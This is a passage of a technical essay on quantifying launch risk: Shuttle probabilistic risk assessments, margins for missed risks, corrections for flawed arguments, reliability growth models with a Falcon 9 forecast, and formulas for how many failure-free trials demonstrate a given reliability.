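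None of this corrects for the vehicle's newness, because failure rates mostly come from parts that have been in use for years. The tree also follows the connections the designers intended. Benjamin and colleagues judge PRA generally effective at finding combinations of part failures that spread through those connections, but typically poor at finding other interactions. On Challenger, for example, hot gas leaked through a joint in a solid rocket booster and struck the fuel tank beside it. A new vehicle still contains undiscovered faults of this sort, so a PRA describes a mature vehicle better than a new one.

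### What analysts calculated for the Shuttle

NASA had already tried such calculations for Apollo. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one put the chance of success below 5%. The NASA administrator feared that the numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, trace this underestimate to analysts deliberately using high failure figures for each subsystem. If twenty subsystems each fail 1% of the time, the whole system succeeds 82% of the time, but an analyst who cautiously enters 5% for each gets 36%.

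The Shuttle's early estimates mostly erred in the other direction. Benjamin and colleagues collect the main ones.

| Date | Method | Risk of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of ascent, entry and landing, covering some systems | 1 in 131 |
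| 1998 | Similar, without integrating the Shuttle's elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs, after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | Later PRA applied in hindsight to the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The first two rows differ mainly in how much weight the analysts gave the record. NASA needed a safety study because the Shuttle was going to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. Jones reports that the first study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid rocket boosters, and that NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead. The Air Force objected that the analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction".

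NASA's Johnson Space Center used a figure of 1 in 100,000 for the chance of a booster failure, the kind that later destroyed Challenger. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that NASA's experts had given this figure without a formal analysis, and that NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Feynman found managers quoting the same figure for the loss of the whole Shuttle, while working engineers said roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

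Opinions about the main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and NASA management 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman also estimated the risk from undiscovered engine faults. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 in the first half and 3 in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this implied a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission. Three engines would triple the chance, but the Shuttle could survive some engine failures, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum for the mission. This figure excluded known but unsolved problems. His guess of one surprise is rough, but it is based on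 how often surprises had occurred, which no fault tree includes.

Managers knew about the problem with Challenger's booster joint but rated its risk too low. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. A bridge's design has failed if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, even if the bridge is still standing. Analysts can also include near misses of this kind in the calculation. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later Bayesian analysis by Kaplan, which showed that the near misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher failure probability.

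The 1995 estimate also varies with the source. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, and The New York Times reported 1 in 145. Even at 1 in 145, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 113 flights was about 55%, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*.

*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a PRA to which almost 200 people contributed. The PRA put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 85, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 123 and 1 in 59. Hamlin and colleagues considered this in close agreement with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the analysts already knew about both accidents when they built the model. The record is also a weak test, since it gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1 in 360 to 1 in 20, which also includes the 1998 estimate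 of 1 in 234.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) made the retrospective estimate by applying the current PRA to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. An account by collectSPACE earlier that year put the risk on each of the first nine flights at 1 in 9, a third higher than the later figure of 1 in 12. If each of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident had carried a risk of 1 in 12, the chance that all of them would return would have been 12%, so the retrospective estimate may be somewhat high. The 1982 estimates fit the record far worse, because even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of a loss within 25 flights is only 2.5%.

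Some of the early risk came from the software, which NASA added to the PRA partly because of work by James Orr, who had helped to verify the software. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes the retrospective study's estimate that a software error had a 1 in 600 chance of destroying the Shuttle on its first flight. In September 1981, five months after that flight, a crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main flight computers froze in the simulator. The same fault had been in the software on the first flight. It occurred only if the third engine failed about a second after the second one, within a half-second window, and no earlier test had used that timing.

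### Estimating what a PRA misses

Engineers routinely keep a reserve for a spacecraft's mass, cost and schedule, but NASA did not require one for calculated safety. Benjamin and colleagues set out to estimate how large such a reserve should be. They examined unknown and underappreciated risks, which are failure scenarios that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) omits or rates far too low.

The Shuttle analysis started from the retrospective probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and estimated the risk analysts would have calculated without the lessons of the two accidents. It did this by replacing the probabilities of debris strikes and solid rocket motor failure with the much lower values assessed for the modern Shuttle. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk in the retrospective PRA was about 5 times the risk calculated this way. The analysis classes both accidents as underappreciated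 rather than unknown risks, because engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle.

They then turned to 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. The table shows six of them and the totals. It covers launches up to 1999 and leaves out partial failures.

| System | First launch | Failures in first five launches | Failures in all launches |
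|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | Success | 3 | 88 of 1,573 (5.6%) |
| Atlas | Success | 3 | 39 of 297 (13.1%) |
| Delta | Failure | 1 | 14 of 271 (5.2%) |
| Ariane | Success | 2 | 8 of 117 (6.8%) |
| Space Shuttle | Success | 0 | 1 of 94 (1.1%) |
| Zenit | Success | 0 | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
| All 19 systems | 5 of 19 failed (26%) | 21 of 75 (28%) | 251 of 3,665 (6.8%) |

The early failure rate was about four times the overall rate, but a PRA would not necessarily have been wrong by that factor, because known risks also fall as a vehicle matures, and Soyuz and Molniya, with their long record, supply 43% of all the launches. For three systems, Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the fall in known risks from the effect of risks a PRA would have missed. They estimated that the initial risk was about 10 times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, 3 times for Atlas and no higher than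 the known risk for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor. No PRAs existed for the early launchers, so the researchers based the known risk on their own reading of the failure history.

The Reactor Safety Study, an American PRA of 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial nuclear reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known type of risk. The control room at Three Mile Island lacked instruments to show what was happening, and the operators at Chernobyl took actions that risk analysts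 did not model at the time.

They used these cases to derive a margin for systems that have not yet operated. The margin ratio is the missing risk divided by the calculated risk, so a ratio of 4 means the true risk is five times the calculated one. The last column applies each ratio to a calculated risk of 1 in 500.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence | 1 in 500 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
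| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk now level | Four launch systems after 125 flights | 1 in 500 |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta | 1 in 250 |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety; or significant pressure and new technology, but safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle as it might have been with later improvements | 1 in 167 |
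| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | The Shuttle | 1 in 100 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond experience, safety clearly second | Soyuz and Molniya | 1 in 50 |

The researchers give 4 as the typical ratio for a complex system with little or no operating experience. If the highest acceptable risk on a first flight is 1 in 100, the risk calculated by the PRA must therefore be 1 in 500 or lower. They also note that the costs of Apollo, the Shuttle, and the Hubble and Webb space telescopes grew to between 3 and 4.6 times the early estimates, and they suspect that the same optimism and pressure affect safety.

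The evidence that PRAs understate early risk is good, but the sizes of these margins are much less certain. With only three core melts, the 90% confidence interval for the reactor ratio runs from about 1 to about 10. The prediction was also for American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. The margin table has five levels and draws mainly on four launch systems, so no data are left to test it on. Delta's own ratio implied a margin of zero, but the table uses Delta to support a margin of 1. Benjamin and colleagues also used reliability gains in aircraft and army equipment as evidence, but they divided those gains by 2 to remove the effect of better technology, and they took that divisor from the Shuttle.

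The Shuttle's factor of 5 has a different weakness, which is that it compares two hindsight calculations. The smaller figure stands in for a PRA that nobody carried out before Challenger. The estimates people did make needed very different corrections. Multiplying the 1982 figure of 1 in 1,000 by five gives 1 in 200, still far below a risk of around 1 in 10, while multiplying the 1983 figure of 1 in 35 by five gives 1 in 7, which is too high. Benjamin and colleagues apply their margins only to thorough PRAs whose known risks agree with the record of similar systems, which excludes most of the early Shuttle estimates.

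### When the argument itself may be flawed

A multiplier fails badly when the calculated risk is tiny. Even a factor of ten turns 1 in 100,000 into only 1 in 10,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general correction. A risk calculation yields the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The probability that matters also has to cover the case where the argument is flawed:

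P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster and A is the event that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the calculated risk, and P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

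For a launcher, the record of similar vehicles suggests a value for P(X|not A). *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the general point that when a model is flawed, one should move back towards one's prior. In the table below, the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the launcher has a 10% chance of failing, the rate that Cross and Vesely found for early American flights.

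| Calculated risk | Risk allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 168 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Zero | 1 in 200 |

Once the calculated risk is below about 1 in 1,000, lowering it further hardly changes the total risk. To believe that the total is even as low as 2 in 100,000, one would have to put the chance of a flawed argument at about 1 in 10,000. The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for an accelerator disaster. At that level the calculated risk adds almost nothing to the total, which depends on how far the argument can be trusted.

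Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedicine, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though they know that lives depend on them. These rates are only a loose guide to engineering, because a safety analysis is checked more than most papers but has many more steps, and a small slip may not change the conclusion.

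A risk estimate can be wrong because of errors in theory, model or calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A leftover piece of computer code destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

Their most detailed case is the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the chance of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would see a surviving planet whether or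 not such disasters were common. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. So a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and P(X|not A) may be very small. Nobody has a good way to estimate it for colliders, but rockets have failed often enough to allow an estimate.

One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that even with a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million.

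A second, independent argument lowers the minimum risk. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the launcher's minimum risk in the table drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4,000. Full independence is hard to get because two teams working from the same drawings and failure data will share many of their mistakes.

### PRA as a way to rank risks

These objections apply to the total that a PRA produces, but many engineers use PRA mainly to compare risks. After Challenger, NASA reviewed its list of critical items, the parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle, and the list grew from 2,369 entries to 4,686. The list did not show which items deserved attention first. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that in two trial PRAs, a small number of the listed items carried most of the risk. The trials also identified important failure scenarios that NASA's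 earlier methods had missed. One trial showed that adding a backup power unit did not always improve safety, because each unit could leak hydrazine fuel and start a fire.

In the 2009 assessment, ten scenarios made up 74% of the calculated risk. Small meteoroids and orbital debris ranked first, at 1 in 277 per flight. Debris during ascent had fallen from first place to third since 2006, as its estimated risk dropped from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues attribute this drop to reduced foam loss, along with inspection, repair and crew rescue in orbit. Managers used the PRA in flight readiness reviews and in deciding on a mission to the Hubble telescope, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*.

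A PRA can rank risks correctly even when its total is wrong, for example when every probability is five times too low. A comparison of two designs can also be right when both assessments leave out the same risks. But errors are rarely so uniform. The two scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues had to adjust for the early Shuttle were the ones that later killed two crews. Money spent according to a list that rated them low would have gone to other risks. Rankings also change when the data change. A crack in a turbine wheel was outside the Shuttle's top ten risks in 2006 and ranked ninth in 2009, after analysts replaced failure probabilities that they could no longer support.

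The most successful ranking concerned the Shuttle's heat shield. In the early 1990s, a study found that 15% of the black tiles on the Shuttle's underside accounted for 85% of the risk of an accident caused by tile failure, so inspectors knew where to look first. It also traced part of the risk to insulation breaking off the external fuel tank and hitting the tiles. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned that different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. Two years later, insulation from the tank struck the leading edge of Columbia's wing, which the tile study had not covered.

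## How reliability grows with experience

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane reported that several kinds of aircraft equipment failed less often as their total operating time grew. For each kind, he divided the operating time so far by the number of failures so far, which gives the cumulative mean time between failures. This figure rose with total operating time in roughly a straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. Analysts have since used curves of the same form to project how a launcher will improve after its risky first flights.

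### From Duane's graph to a growth curve

A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law. If T is the total operating time, θ(T) is the cumulative mean time between failures and β is the slope of the line, then

θ(T) = θ₀ × (T/T₀)^β

where θ₀ is the value at some starting time T₀. The cumulative figure includes all the early failures, so it understates how good the equipment has become. The current value follows from the number of failures so far, N(T) = T/θ(T), which grows in proportion to T^(1−β). Differentiating gives a current failure rate of (1 − β) × N(T)/T, so the current mean time between failures is

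θ(T)/(1 − β)

The Shuttle engines, for example, had about 13 serious failures in their first 125,000 seconds of running and 3 in the next 125,000, by Feynman's count. The cumulative mean time between failures therefore rose from about 9,600 seconds to 15,600 while the running time doubled, giving a slope of 0.70. The current mean is 15,600/0.30, or about 52,000 seconds, more than three times the cumulative figure. At that rate, a 500-second burn has about a 1 in 100 chance of a serious engine failure. But any two points lie on a straight line, so these figures don't test whether the engines followed Duane's law.

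Larry Crow, at the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model in the 1970s. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the number of failures by time T has a Poisson distribution with mean λT^β, and the failure rate at that moment is λβT^(β−1). An analyst can estimate λ and β from the exact failure times and attach confidence limits. Duane's graph is a poor basis for such limits because each point includes all earlier failures, which makes the line look smoother than the data are.

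β has opposite meanings in the two models. Crow's β is one minus Duane's, so the Shuttle engines have a β of 0.70 in Duane's notation and 0.30 in Crow's. A value near 1 means rapid improvement in Duane's model and almost no improvement in Crow's. The text below always uses Duane's β.

Benjamin and colleagues report that initial risks were up to 12 times the mature risks in Duane's data, and up to 6 times in AMSAA's data on army helicopters, missiles, radar and navigation systems. With a slope of 0.45, each doubling of operating time cuts the failure rate by 27%, so reducing it to a twelfth takes 250 times the initial operating time.

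### A forecast for Falcon 9

For a launcher, flights can replace hours. Everett and Dezfuli write the reliability of flight number T as

R = 1 − αT^(−β)

Since 1 raised to any power is 1, α is the failure probability of the first flight. If β is positive, reliability rises towards 100%. A second formula, R = (1 − α)T^β, applies when β is negative, which describes a rocket that becomes less reliable.

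The curve describes the average rocket well. With α set to the 28% failure rate that Yoo and Kim found on first flights and β set to 0.45, it gives failure rates of 20% for second flights and 14% for fifth flights. The actual rates were 19% and 13%.

Everett and Dezfuli gave α a uniform prior from 0 to 1. For β they chose a triangular prior that starts at −0.5, peaks at 0.45 and ends at 1, which leaves about an 18% chance that the rocket is getting worse. They based the peak on an American government handbook of engineering statistics, which lists slopes between 0.3 and 0.6 for nearly all reliability improvement tests, and on their own estimates of 0.41 for the Shuttle and 0.50 for both Atlas V and Delta IV. The Atlas V and Delta IV estimates are weak support because those rockets had failed too rarely for the data to give a reliable slope.

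The data were Falcon 9's 18 successes followed by one failure. The analyst measures how well a pair of values for α and β fits by multiplying the probabilities that the curve gives for each flight's actual result, so the order of the results matters. Because the only failure came last, the best-fitting β was −0.035, which means slow deterioration. The forecast of growth came entirely from the prior.

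The mean reliability forecast for flight 20 was 93.8%, with a 90% range from 83.9% to 99.1%. By flight 40 the mean rose to 95%, with a 5% chance that reliability would be 99.4% or higher. By one calculation, NASA's crew safety requirement would need a mean of 99.3%, which the forecast would not reach until flight 129 even if every later flight succeeded.

### What Falcon 9 did next

By 30 November 2026, Falcon 9 had flown 707 times, not counting the larger Falcon Heavy. Of the 688 flights since the forecast, only flight 354, in July 2024, failed. Flight 129 took place in 2021, with no flight failures since the forecast. SpaceX also lost a rocket and its satellite in September 2016, when they exploded during fuelling for a ground test.

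The forecast of Falcon 9's reliability was much too low. The average failure probability it predicted fell from 6.2% at flight 20 to 5% at flight 40. If the failure probability had kept falling at that rate with each doubling of the number of flights, Falcon 9 would have had about 5 failures between flights 20 and 128, and about 19 by now. Under the forecast's posterior, though, the run of 334 successes that began with flight 20 still had roughly a 1 in 20 chance.

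Most of the error came from assuming that the failure on flight 19 was still good evidence about the rocket on flight 20. On a curve with a slope of 0.45, the failure probability falls by only about 2% of its value between those two flights. But between them, SpaceX investigated the accident and concluded that a steel strut holding a helium bottle had probably snapped at about 2,000 pounds of force, a fifth of its certified strength. Tests of thousands of similar struts found several more weak ones. SpaceX stopped using that type of strut, decided to pull-test every replacement, and began extra audits of parts from outside suppliers.

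The table shows the estimated probability that flight 20 fails, both with the earlier failure counted in full and with it left out. Leaving it out assumes that the repair completely removed its cause.

| Assumptions | Failure counted in full | Failure left out |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and Dezfuli's growth curve and priors | 6.2% | About 3% |
| Prior fitted to Cross and Vesely's figures, with no growth | 5.7% | 0.8% |

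A prior based on real launchers hardly changes the estimate if the analyst counts the failure in full. If the analyst leaves the failure out, the same prior gives 0.8% even without any reliability growth, which is much closer to what happened. The flat prior on α therefore matters too, but mainly once the analyst gives credit for the repair.

Luck is another possible explanation. A rocket that was already 99.5% reliable would have a 9% chance of at least one failure in 19 flights. Falcon 9 may have been nearly that reliable all along, and its flight record is consistent with either this or a very effective repair.

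Leaving the failure out entirely before flight 20 would have been rash, since nobody had yet flown the repaired rocket. ReliaWiki's *Failure Discounting* describes a more gradual method. After S successful trials since the repair, the old failure counts as

1 − (1 − C)^(1/S)

of a failure, where C is a chosen confidence level. With C at 90%, the failure still counts as 0.9 after one success and 0.684 after two. After the 20 successes from flight 20 to flight 39, it would have counted as 0.11.

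An average slope is a poor guide to any one programme, even when it fits the average rocket closely. Russia's Proton had flown 431 times by February 2026, and 48 of those flights were not fully successful. The curve with α at 28% and β at 0.45 predicts about 14. For Falcon 9's 707 flights it predicts 18, but the actual number is 3, including an early partial failure.

### The Shuttle improved in steps

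Everett and Dezfuli estimated a slope of 0.41 for the Shuttle, which implies that its risk on the 25th flight, when Challenger was lost, was about a quarter of its risk on the first. Hamlin, however, found no appreciable improvement over those 25 flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports figures from the same study showing that the risk fell only from 1 in 9 to 1 in 10 after the ninth flight.

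After that, the risk changed in steps. Benjamin and colleagues read the sizes of the main steps from Hamlin's results. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and smaller reductions followed. In the late 1990s, a change to the foam on the external tank raised the risk by about 80%. The changes after Columbia then cut it by about 35%. Since 1.8 × 0.65 is 1.17, the last two steps together left the risk about 17% higher than if neither had happened.

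Environmental regulations, not flight safety, prompted the foam change. Manufacturers had made the foam with a chemical that damages the ozone layer, and the regulations ended production of that chemical in 1995 (NASA, 2013). The replacement foam shed more debris. After a flight in November 1997, inspectors found 109 damaged places more than an inch across on the Shuttle's underside, compared with a previous average of 13.

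In a later paper on the increases, Hamlin gives other causes. NASA traded safety margin for performance, disabled the ejection seats that the first crews had, and introduced an engine upgrade with unintended side effects. A growth curve with a positive β cannot represent any of these, because on such a curve every flight is safer than the one before.

Hamlin's method exaggerates the steps somewhat. She calculated the risk only at flights chosen for historical events and major redesigns, so gradual improvements between them would be hard to see. But the method isn't needed to explain the flat stretch before Challenger, because nobody had fixed the booster joint, which was one of the largest dangers.

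### Growth as the removal of defects

The smooth curve and the steps are compatible if a new vehicle contains a number of separate defects, each with its own chance of causing a failure on any flight. Engineers find a defect when it causes a failure, and then remove it. A defect that causes a failure with probability q per flight is still there after n flights with probability (1 − q)^n. Its average contribution to the risk on the next flight is therefore

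q(1 − q)^n

The table follows an invented rocket with three independent defects and perfect repairs.

| Flight | Defect with q = 1 in 5 | Defect with q = 1 in 20 | Defect with q = 1 in 200 | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.48% | 6.2% |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 0.40% | 0.39% | 0.8% |
| 200 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.18% | 0.18% |

The large defects usually show up first, so the risk averaged over many imaginary rockets of the same design falls quickly and then more slowly. But a single rocket's risk stays level until a defect causes a failure, and then drops when engineers remove the defect. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) likewise describes the pattern and extent of growth in any one military system as random, because the failures that reveal defects are random.

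The formula also sets a limit that doesn't depend on how dangerous the defects are. After n flights, the contribution q(1 − q)^n is largest when q is 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/(n + 1). A very dangerous defect has probably caused a failure and been repaired by then, and a very mild one adds little risk. After 50 flights, each original defect adds at most about 0.7 percentage points to the average risk. A rocket that began with three defects would have an average risk of at most 2.2%, and one that began with thirty could still have a risk near 20%. The analyst still has to guess how many defects there were, and the limit doesn't hold if repairs are imperfect or add new defects.

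New defects are common in practice. In *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, Morse, Putney and Fragola studied Centaur, an American upper stage that has flown on several rockets. Its overall failure rate understates the risk of its first launches by a factor of almost 10 and overstates the risk of its last launches by a factor of more than 3, so the risk fell roughly thirtyfold. But several failures came from design changes made to improve the stage or adapt it to a new rocket. The reliability growth curve for the whole family was an average of separate curves, one for each configuration.

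This makes Falcon 9's record more surprising. Its 20th flight was the first of a new version, Full Thrust, and if each version had its own growth curve, the predicted risk would have risen again at that flight.

Launchers also fly too seldom to get far along their reliability growth curves. Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues (2012), in *Launch vehicle reliability growth*, warn that a launcher may retire before it matures, so anyone choosing between designs should compare the risk over all the flights each will make. On the average curve, the failure probability is about 7% on flight 20, but it averages about 12% over the first 20 flights, or 2.3 expected failures. Mattenberger and colleagues also conclude that early success depends more on how much flight experience a rocket's parts already have than on the calculated reliability of its components.

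### Growth before the first flight

A growth curve alone doesn't help estimate a first flight's chance of success, because when T is 1, β drops out of the formula and only α remains. Everett and Dezfuli's method, which uses a uniform prior on α, gives a first flight a 50% chance of success. They call this overly pessimistic for Falcon 9. But by the eighth flight, the string of successes had raised the estimate above what they thought justified after the failure on flight 19.

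Reliability growth can lower the estimated chance of failure on a first flight only if some of that growth has already happened, for example on an older vehicle that the new one is based on. Thor failed on 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and Delta's designers could start from a list of what had gone wrong.

The other way is to find defects on the ground. Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*, defines reliability growth as removing a prototype's design weaknesses by discovering failure modes, analysing them and correcting them effectively. Nothing in this definition requires a flight, so a test can count towards growth if it exposes the defects that a flight would expose. Suppose tests can expose a share g of the risk, and that this share falls along the growth curve with each test while the rest stays the same. After n tests,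 the failure probability of the first flight is

α × [g(n + 1)^(−β) + (1 − g)]

For a rocket with α at 50% and β at 0.45, 20 ground tests lower the risk of failure on the first flight to 13% if they can expose every defect (g = 1). If they can expose only half of the risk (g = 0.5), 20 tests lower it to 31% and 200 tests to 27%, and no number of tests would bring it below 25%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that g was 1 would estimate the risk after 200 tests at under 5%.

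The hard part is knowing g. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis* advises that tests should reproduce the conditions of use. Subsystem tests tend to miss interactions, and tests can miss a defect even in a single part, as they did with Falcon 9's struts. The strut design had passed certification at 10,000 pounds, and photographs taken before the stage was closed up showed no flaw. But the steel in some struts had a poor grain structure, which certifying the design could not reveal.

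### Noticing failures and surviving them

Flights and tests remove defects only if someone recognises what has gone wrong. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists leaks or other problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. Each of those flights counted as a success, so a growth model based only on successes and failures would have raised its reliability estimate every time. Johnson lists only four more flights with seal problems between the redesign and the end of 1996.

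The history of foam loss from the space shuttle's external tank was similar. NASA required that the tank not shed large, dangerous pieces, yet shuttles returned with an average of about 30 marks more than an inch across in their tiles. *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* (Harwood, 2003) reports that tank engineers had worried about a catastrophic impact for more than 20 years, but that NASA never treated the shedding as a reason not to fly.

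The foam that struck Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six earlier losses of this type, from June 1983 to October 2002. NASA accepted the third as a known risk, missed the fourth and fifth, and did not class the sixth as an anomaly. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the accident board counted seven losses from that ramp in the 72 missions with usable pictures. The defect therefore appeared on about one in ten of those missions, and NASA left it uncorrected for two decades because the early losses did little harm.

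SpaceX has better evidence about Falcon 9's first stage because it lands and inspects most of those stages after flight. All three of the rocket's complete losses, including one on the ground, began in the second stage, which SpaceX does not recover.

A programme also has to survive its failures to learn from them, so records of reliability growth come disproportionately from programmes that survived. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, and a company with less money would have stopped there. The three launchers that Everett and Dezfuli used to set their slope all had long histories, while Europa, which failed on all four of its attempts to reach orbit, never had a mature period to measure. The same selection affects averages by flight number. If the worst rockets drop out early, the average for later flights rises even if no rocket improves.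 The Aerospace Corporation (2019) counts 11 small launchers with a first flight, 7 of them successful, but only one family with more than 20 flights.

The Shuttle programme continued after both of its accidents, but they killed 14 people, and the two largest safety improvements since its first flight were made only after those accidents.

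## How many successful tests show a given reliability

Growth curves describe a system that engineers keep changing. For a demonstration test, they freeze the design and decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow, which is zero in the simplest plan.

### Clean trials

If a system works with probability R on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability R^n. A system less reliable than R passes less often than that. To claim reliability R at confidence level C, engineers therefore choose n so that R^n is no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives the success-run formula:

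n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

The result is rounded up to a whole number of trials. For 95% reliability at 50% confidence, ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) is 13.5, so the test needs 14 trials with no failures.

| Reliability to show | Confidence level | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one failure allowed | Clean trials with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 14 | 34 | 13 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 | 298 |
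| 99.63% (1 failure in 270) | 50% | 187 | 453 | 186 |
| 99.63% (1 failure in 270) | 95% | 808 | 1,279 | 807 |

NASA limits the risk of losing the crew during a commercial mission to the space station to 1 in 270. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 808 flights without a failure, more than Falcon 9's entire record of 707 flights.

When R is near 1, the number of successful tests n needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the failure probability, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(R) is close to −(1 − R). This approximation, called the rule of three, also gives an upper limit on the failure probability after a run of successful tests. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/300, or 1%. At 50% confidence the 3 becomes 0.7, so that level requires far fewer tests.

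It is cheap because it rules out little. A system with only 90% reliability would pass the 14-trial test 23% of the time.

### Allowing a failure

If the plan allows one failure, a system passes with either no failures or exactly one, and n has to satisfy

R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C

Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is allowed. The longer test is less likely to reject a good system. A system that is 99.9% reliable has a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial test, but only an 8% chance of failing the 473-trial test.

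Engineers have to choose the test plan before they start. Suppose they run 299 trials, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473 trials in the hope of passing under the plan that allows one failure. A system with exactly 99% reliability now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% and lowers the real confidence level to about 92%.

Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives almost the same numbers. After n failure-free trials, the posterior probability that the reliability is below R is R^(n+1), so the required number of trials is always one smaller. This is why *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 failure-free trials for 99.9% reliability at 99% confidence, while the success-run formula gives 4,603.

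The results match because the uniform prior gives only a 1% chance, before the test, that the reliability is 99% or better, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the trials. An engineer with sound reasons to expect higher reliability could justify a shorter test.

### What the formula assumes

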